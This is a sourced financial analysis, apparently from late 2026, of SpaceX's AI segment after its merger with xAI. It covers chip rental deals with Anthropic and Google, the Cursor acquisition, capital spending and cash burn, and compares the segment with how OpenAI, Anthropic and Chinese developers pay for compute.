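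The rental contracts quickly improved the segment's results. Between the first and second quarters, its revenue rose by $1.74 billion and its adjusted EBITDA rose by $1.76 billion, so its running costs did not rise. xAI was probably already paying for the electricity and staff needed to run many of these chips, so renting them out added little to its costs.

The cost figures suggest that some of the rented chips had been used to train Grok. Research and development costs, which include the computing used for training, fell by $201 million between the two quarters, while the direct cost of serving customers rose by $650 million. SpaceX also expanded its total capacity from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts during that time, so some of the rented chips could be new.

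Fortune (2026) reported that the contracts had brought the AI segment into positive adjusted EBITDA "for the first time". It was the first time since xAI started spending heavily, but SpaceX's recast accounts also show a positive figure for 2023, when the segment was mostly X.

The largest known contract is with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The 36 payments from June 2026 would total $45 billion, slightly more than the $40 billion SpaceX spent on equipment for the AI segment in the first nine months of 2026.

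However, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Once that right applies, SpaceX can rely on only about three months' rent at a time, or $3.75 billion, from servers it expects to last five to six years. SpaceX also benefits from the short notice period, because it can take the chips back if it needs them for Grok or finds a customer willing to pay more.

One customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, close to the $1.6 billion from all the new computing contracts that quarter. The customer was apparently Anthropic. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, half of the AI segment's revenue.

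Google is renting computing capacity from SpaceX even though it designs its own AI chips and runs a large cloud business, so the shortage of capacity must be severe, at least for now. Google could probably replace SpaceX's chips with its own once it has built enough of them.

SpaceX put the contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion. The figure covers only the period in which neither side can cancel, and includes revenue already received. Subtracting the $1.6 billion from that quarter leaves about $12.5 billion. Anthropic's three-month notice period would account for only $3.75 billion of this. The rest must come from firmer commitments by other customers, or from an initial period in which Anthropic cannot cancel.

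The $14.1 billion of firm sales was less than the AI segment spent on equipment in the same quarter. SpaceX signed more agreements afterward, and its revenue outside advertising rose by another $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic moved to the full rate, that would explain about $2.2 billion of the increase. SpaceX attributes the segment's growth to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but doesn't give an amount for each.

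### Paying for Cursor with shares

During the second quarter, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. SpaceX had already trained Grok 4.5, released in July, alongside Cursor. Cursor gives SpaceX software to sell to programmers and their employers, a market where xAI had been weak.

SpaceX appears to have paid for Cursor almost entirely in stock. Its share count rose by about 405 million, from about 13.18 billion on June 30 to 13.58 billion by October 15, according to its third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). Gerut's estimate that 72 million shares were worth $10.5 billion implies a price of about $146 a share, at which the new shares were worth $59 billion. That is very close to Cursor's price, though some of the new shares may have been awards to staff.

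The Cursor purchase increased the number of SpaceX shares by only 3%. If xAI had made the purchase on its own, at its $250 billion merger valuation, it would have had to give Cursor's owners about 19% of the enlarged company, in private shares with no market price. The merger and the listing therefore gave xAI a way to make large acquisitions without using cash.

SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock, which reduced existing shareholders' stake in the rest of the company. The purchase does not appear in the AI segment's capital expenditure, so the cash shortfall leaves out a large part of what SpaceX has invested in AI since the merger.

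### Spending plans and investors' reactions

SpaceX gave no spending forecast with its second-quarter results and no full-year spending forecast in its third-quarter release. Analysts expected capital expenditure of about $70 billion in 2026. The company had spent $48.1 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about $22 billion in the last quarter to match that estimate, more than in any quarter so far.

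Analysts expect spending to reach $197.4 billion in 2028, according to figures that Gerut attributes to Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha research at S&P Global. Starlink's segment would account for $22.8 billion of that, more than five times its 2025 level. SpaceX is buying radio spectrum and launching larger satellites for Starlink, and the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it would soon compete with the three biggest US mobile carriers. If Starlink's spending grows as expected, it may have little cash left for AI even though its profits are rising.

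Otto also expects debt to grow nearly sevenfold, from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The starting figure looks wrong, because SpaceX's balance sheet shows only $22.9 billion of debt and finance leases at the end of 2025. Total liabilities, which also include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments, were $50.75 billion. If the forecast for 2029 refers to debt alone, borrowing would grow about fifteenfold.

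Musk has offered a revenue target instead of a spending limit. After the second-quarter results, The Next Web reported that he expected $1 trillion of revenue by 2030. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58 billion a year, so it would have to grow about seventeenfold to reach that target.

SpaceX's listing in June gave it enough cash for almost three years at the burn rate of early 2026. At the second-quarter rate, the $100 billion it held at the end of June would last about 19 months. Its cash and cash equivalents fell from $93.5 billion to $51.3 billion in the third quarter. That drop is more than twice the quarter's capital expenditure, so SpaceX probably moved some of the money into marketable securities, which it reports separately.

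Investors initially disliked the spending. SpaceX's shares closed at $125.33 on August 4, before the second-quarter results, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They fell more than 8% in late trading, although revenue and earnings beat analysts' expectations. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) attributes the fall to capital expenditure of $18.4 billion, compared with a forecast of about $13 billion.

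Some investors may have sold because they expected more shares to reach the market soon, whatever they thought of the spending. Two days later, early shareholders would be free to sell hundreds of millions of shares that they had agreed to hold after the listing. Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst, thought most of those shares would be sold, because their owners had held them for years and paid very little.

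Analysts reacted more favorably. After the August results, they sharply raised their estimates of SpaceX's future earnings and capital expenditure, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). In October the shares traded at about $146, above the $135 listing price, even though SpaceX had kept spending at a similar rate. Investors seem to have tolerated the spending once it came with fast revenue growth, but two quarters are too few to show how long they will keep doing so.

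### Demand from outside the technology industry

In an October interview with Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, MoffettNathanson analyst Craig Moffett argued that businesses outside the technology industry will eventually have to pay for the AI boom, EconoTimes reports. An AI developer can use its investors' money to rent chips from SpaceX for a while. But if banks, manufacturers, hospitals and other customers do not buy enough AI services, the investors will stop funding the developer, and it will rent fewer chips.

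SpaceX is exposed to this problem because its three named computing customers are all technology companies. It does not identify its customers' industries in its filing or state how much AI revenue comes from outside technology. Rising rental revenue therefore shows that AI developers want more chips, but not whether they are earning enough to keep paying for them.

SpaceX may still be receiving money from other industries indirectly through Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. An insurance company that pays for Claude, for example, helps Anthropic pay SpaceX. A better test of Moffett's argument would be how much of its rent Anthropic covers with revenue from customers, but SpaceX's accounts don't include that figure. SpaceX also has some customers of its own through Cursor and Grok.

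The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and that AI-linked revenue will be at most $3.6 trillion, according to a summary by EconoTimes. Gartner also expects more than 80% of the specialist companies that rent out AI chips to lose their independence by then. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but SpaceX would be in a stronger position than most of those companies because it has Starlink's earnings and can use spare chips for Grok.

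If demand weakened, SpaceX could stop ordering chips, and its cash shortfall would shrink quickly. The chips it already owned would be a bigger problem. Anthropic could leave with three months' notice while other developers were also cutting back, and SpaceX would then have to find new tenants when rents were falling, while its depreciation and debt payments continued.

### How much the merger changed

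The results support the view that SpaceX's money let xAI expand much faster. The AI segment's shortfall for the first half of 2026 was $23.0 billion, almost exactly the cash xAI probably had after its January fundraising. At the pace SpaceX chose, xAI alone would have run out of money around the end of June unless it had found more, though Tesla's $2 billion and another chip lease might have let it last somewhat longer.

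SpaceX itself was spending in anticipation of the listing. It began the second quarter with $23.7 billion in cash and securities and burned about $16 billion during the quarter, although the money from the listing arrived only in mid-June. Spending at that rate would have been reckless if SpaceX had not expected to raise a large sum.

Most of this spending was also optional when the year began. Unpaid equipment bills and existing contracts can account for at most $9.8 billion of the $28.5 billion that SpaceX spent on equipment in the first half, so managers must have committed to at least $18.7 billion after the start of the year. They could have made some of those commitments in January, before the merger, but a separate xAI would have struggled to pay for them all.

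Rental revenue largely explains why the AI segment's operating loss disappeared. But even with that revenue, the segment burned more cash per month in the third quarter than in the first, because SpaceX kept buying chips. It is therefore unclear whether the merger turned xAI from a business that consumed cash into a profitable rental business.

xAI could have rented some of its computing capacity to Anthropic without merging into SpaceX. It had built about one gigawatt by the end of March, much of it before the merger. SpaceX's stronger finances may have reassured customers that the data centers would stay open, and SpaceX certainly paid for much of the later expansion. But the rental business used chips in Memphis and had little to do with rockets or satellites.

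This alternative looks surprisingly good on the monthly figures. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month in rent, slightly more than the AI segment's average monthly shortfall of $1.16 billion in 2025. If xAI had kept spending at its 2025 rate and rented the same capacity to Anthropic without much extra running cost, that one contract could have closed the gap. However, xAI would have had fewer chips left for Grok and would still have owed interest on its debts.

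Musk may still have had a financial reason to merge the companies in February. SpaceX signed the cloud agreements in the second quarter, after the merger, and nobody could have known in February how much investors would pay for its shares in June. Musk may have expected xAI to run short of money and then benefited from a chip rental market that turned out to be unusually strong. Or he may have planned all along to rent out spare chips, in which case the cash shortage would have looked less serious to him than to outsiders.

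The rise in spending fits several motives equally well. The merger would have given xAI more money to spend whether its purpose was to rescue xAI, make the listing more attractive, or prepare for data centers in orbit.

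## How other AI developers pay for their computing

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share listing, reports that the company spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026. SpaceX spent $23.6 billion on equipment for its AI segment in the same six months, almost 50 times as much, although Anthropic had nearly five times the segment's revenue. Anthropic rents most of the very large number of chips it needs from other companies, including SpaceX, and any comparison of xAI with its rivals has to allow for that difference.

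### Why raw burn figures mislead

Suppose two developers each need $10 billion of chips that will last five years. One buys them, and the other rents identical chips for $2.5 billion a year, which covers the owner's costs plus some profit. In the first year, the buyer spends $10 billion and the renter $2.5 billion, so the buyer burns four times as much cash for the same computing. Over five years, the renter pays more, $12.5 billion, and doesn't own the chips at the end.

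EBITDA has the opposite bias because it deducts rent but not depreciation. The chips therefore reduce the renter's EBITDA by $2.5 billion a year but don't reduce the buyer's. Operating profit or loss gives a fairer comparison because it includes both the renter's $2.5 billion of rent and the buyer's $2 billion of depreciation.

Compared with rivals that rent their computing, xAI appears to spend more when measured by cash burn and less when measured by adjusted EBITDA. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This was more than 18 times its capital expenditure.

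A developer that rents computing can still order too much. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Anthropic has to pay that $441 billion whether or not customers want the computing, much as SpaceX is left with the chips it has bought. But the obligation adds to Anthropic's cash burn only when the bills fall due.

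Net losses are even less useful for this purpose. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans investors can exchange for shares. The notes became worth more as Anthropic's value rose, and under accounting rules the company had to record that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

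### Revenue, losses and spending compared

Anthropic's 2026 figures in the table come from its prospectus. For 2025, the research group Epoch AI relies on "optimistic" company projections that The Information obtained that December. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts leaked to Zitron (2026), who published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The *Financial Times* verified them. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元* (赵), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. A separate headline on that site put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at nearly $5.7 billion.

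| $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure | Compute bill | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI segment, 2025 | 3.2 | −6.4 | −14.0 | 12.7 | – | Audited; cash flow estimated |
| SpaceX's AI segment, January–June 2026 | 3.4 | −3.7 | −23.0 | 23.6 | – | Unaudited filings; cash flow estimated |
| SpaceX's AI segment, July–September 2026 | 7.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 | −13.8 to −11.2 | 16.4 | – | Unaudited filing; operating result and cash flow estimated |
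| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | – | – | 17.2 | Leak of audited accounts |
| OpenAI, January–March 2026 | 5.7 | – | – | – | – | Press report |
| OpenAI, all of 2026 | – | – | – | – | about 50 | Company commitment |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | −5.2 | – | – | – | Leak of company forecast |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 8.9 | Unaudited, from prospectus |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | – | – | 9.9 | Unaudited, from prospectus |
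| Largest cloud companies together, 2026 | – | – | – | almost 700 | – | Outside forecast |

Anthropic's 2025 result is an EBITDA loss, so its operating loss was probably somewhat larger. OpenAI's 2025 compute figure includes everything it paid Microsoft, about half a billion dollars of which was for sales and marketing. Google and Meta appear only within a group total because their data centers also serve advertising, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI can give only wide ranges for the share of that computing used by their AI laboratories.

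xAI's operating loss in 2025 was not unusually large. The AI segment lost less than a third as much as OpenAI and not much more than Anthropic. xAI stood out for its low revenue. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, it took in $107 million, according to the leaked documents, while Anthropic took in $1,382 million.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's free cash flow was about $26 billion higher than that of SpaceX's AI segment, but its operating result was only $3 billion better. Most of the difference in free cash flow came from SpaceX's chip purchases.

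Anthropic and the AI segment were both close to breaking even in the third quarter, but they earned their revenue differently. Anthropic sold access to Claude. Its operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, without which it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The AI segment mainly rented out chips, some of them to Anthropic, so part of its income came from Anthropic's spending on computing.

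### Where the money comes from

Google and Meta can pay for data centers with advertising profits. Many observers expected Starlink's profits to do the same for xAI. But even the largest technology companies are now spending about as much as they bring in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year.

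The five companies' combined shortfall suggests that even a profitable older business may not cover the whole cost of computing at the current pace. If so, part of the advantage of having such a business is being able to borrow against it, as SpaceX did with Starlink. The total does not show that Google or Meta has run out of spare cash, since one of the other companies may account for the shortfall.

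OpenAI has depended on investors and Microsoft. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About half of the spending went to Microsoft, including $10.6 billion for research and development, probably mostly for training models. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors.

OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion overstates the cash it needed. According to 赵, people familiar with the accounts put the loss at about $8 billion after excluding share-based pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items. The AI segment's cash shortfall that year was $14.0 billion, and it had a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. A cloud company can use such credits to finance a developer with computing instead of money.

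Anthropic has also raised large sums, including $65 billion in May 2026, but has kept most of the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion and the amount still on hand at $131 billion. If those figures are comparable, Anthropic had used up about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, less than the AI segment's shortfall in 2025 alone.

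An AI developer without a parent company can still depend on its rivals for money and computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all bought stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing, use its models and sell competing ones, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents Amazon's servers, some of the money returns to Amazon as revenue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own need for chips first, or learn enough about its plans to compete better.

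Anthropic tries to limit this dependence by spreading its workloads across several suppliers and types of chip. It could pay one of those suppliers, SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion through 2029 under agreements signed between May and October 2026, compared with $45 billion under the first contract. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will buy some of the chips. Its capital expenditure should therefore rise, and its accounts will look more like SpaceX's.

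Anthropic will finance other chips much as xAI did with Valor. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). SpaceX similarly guaranteed xAI's second chip lease, but Anthropic got its backing from a supplier that wanted to sell chips, without merging with another company.

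Customers became Anthropic's main source of money only in 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue covered less than 70% of its compute costs. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, but this fell to $1.72 in the third. That quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

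xAI had neither Anthropic's revenue nor a cloud partner of Microsoft's size, so it relied on outside investors and lenders, first directly and then through SpaceX.

### What a place at the frontier costs

Frontier developers are those with the most capable models. The most commonly quoted measure of their costs is the price of the final training run, the computing that produces one released model. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that this price had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

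Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That rise took a little over three years, so the cost roughly doubled each year, which is at the low end of the earlier range. These estimates include only the part of the chips' cost that matches the share of their working life used by each run, whereas a developer that buys the chips has to pay the full cost.

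The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research computing in 2025, which suggests that this budget doubled in a year.

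AI developers also need computing to serve customers and prepare for the next model, so the cost of a data center is a better guide to the cost of competing. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

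SpaceX's accounts fit the lower figure. The company spent $15.8 billion on its AI segment in the second quarter of 2026 while its capacity grew from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts, or about $40 billion per gigawatt added. The match is rough because equipment bought in one quarter may come into use in another.

A leading AI developer now needs more than one gigawatt of computing capacity. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. Building that much would cost $1.14 trillion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. OpenAI forecasts spending about $750 billion on compute to 2030. The two figures could still be consistent, because when a company rents capacity, the owners pay the upfront cost and the company pays part of the rent after 2030.

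Compute spending is also growing faster than the cost of training runs. Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate of growth, a developer that matched Anthropic's spending one year and then held its budget flat would spend a quarter as much as Anthropic the next year.

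Axios notes that better chips and software are making each unit of computing cheaper, but usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total bills keep rising. It is getting more expensive to be among the leading developers, even though last year's level of performance is getting cheaper to reach.

xAI's spending in 2025 was not excessive by the standards of its main rivals. Equipment purchases in its segment came to $12.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI probably ranked fifth among the leading laboratories in computing at the end of the year. It also estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more computing than Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

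### Can independent developers keep up?

xAI's history is the obvious evidence that a developer without a profitable parent cannot keep up, since it ended up inside a larger company. Executives of companies that rent out AI chips also told The Information about a shortage of capital, which the publication called the main bottleneck in building AI data centers. Their own businesses depend on borrowing to buy chips, so they know the problem well, but they may feel it more than a developer that can rent.

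However, investors were still willing to fund xAI when it merged. xAI could also merge with a much larger company that Musk already controlled, an option few other developers have. His control of SpaceX may explain the merger as much as the cost of AI does. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran short of money, it would probably have to raise more on worse terms, cut its spending or sell itself to a company that could refuse.

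A single merger can show that this way of paying for AI is possible and what it costs the parent company's shareholders, but not that every independent developer will need to merge. One independent developer that keeps up is enough to disprove that claim.

Anthropic had far less computing than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by August 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. These figures scale recent revenue up to a full year, so an unusually good month can inflate them. Anthropic's revenue growth made investors willing to supply more capital than the company had needed so far. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate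 limit on computing for frontier AI.

Some Chinese developers spend far less on computing than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, according to their Hong Kong listing documents. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025 were about 75 times MiniMax's figure and 49 times Z.ai's. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these trail the leading American models by months.

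Part of the reason may be that followers can skip experiments the leaders have already run. They can read published research, study the leaders' models or train on their output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers do save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of the leaders'. Denain and Wu estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. MiniMax's figure fits the explanation, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. With three companies and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence.

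Companies that trail the frontier also earn much less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A small independent company can stay within months of the frontier, at least while others pay to advance it, but it may not earn enough to catch up. xAI could have chosen this cheaper course, but Musk wanted it to lead, and the cost of leading made SpaceX's money very valuable to it.

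The main doubt about Anthropic's example is whether it will last. In December 2025 the company told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029, according to 龙. By November 2026 its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

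Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars in computing costs, but most of its customers pay according to how much they use, and many can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) stresses this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Competition is also affecting prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and that quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

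Anthropic has a large reserve for such a slowdown, with $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Together these sums would cover about two years of the average commitments even if the rest of the business only broke even.

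Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments. To pay $105 billion a year for compute without spending more than half its revenue on it, Anthropic would need about $210 billion in annual sales. It would reach that rate in three more quarters if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. At 10% a quarter, it would take about three years, and the company would need to raise more outside money or renegotiate its contracts in the meantime.
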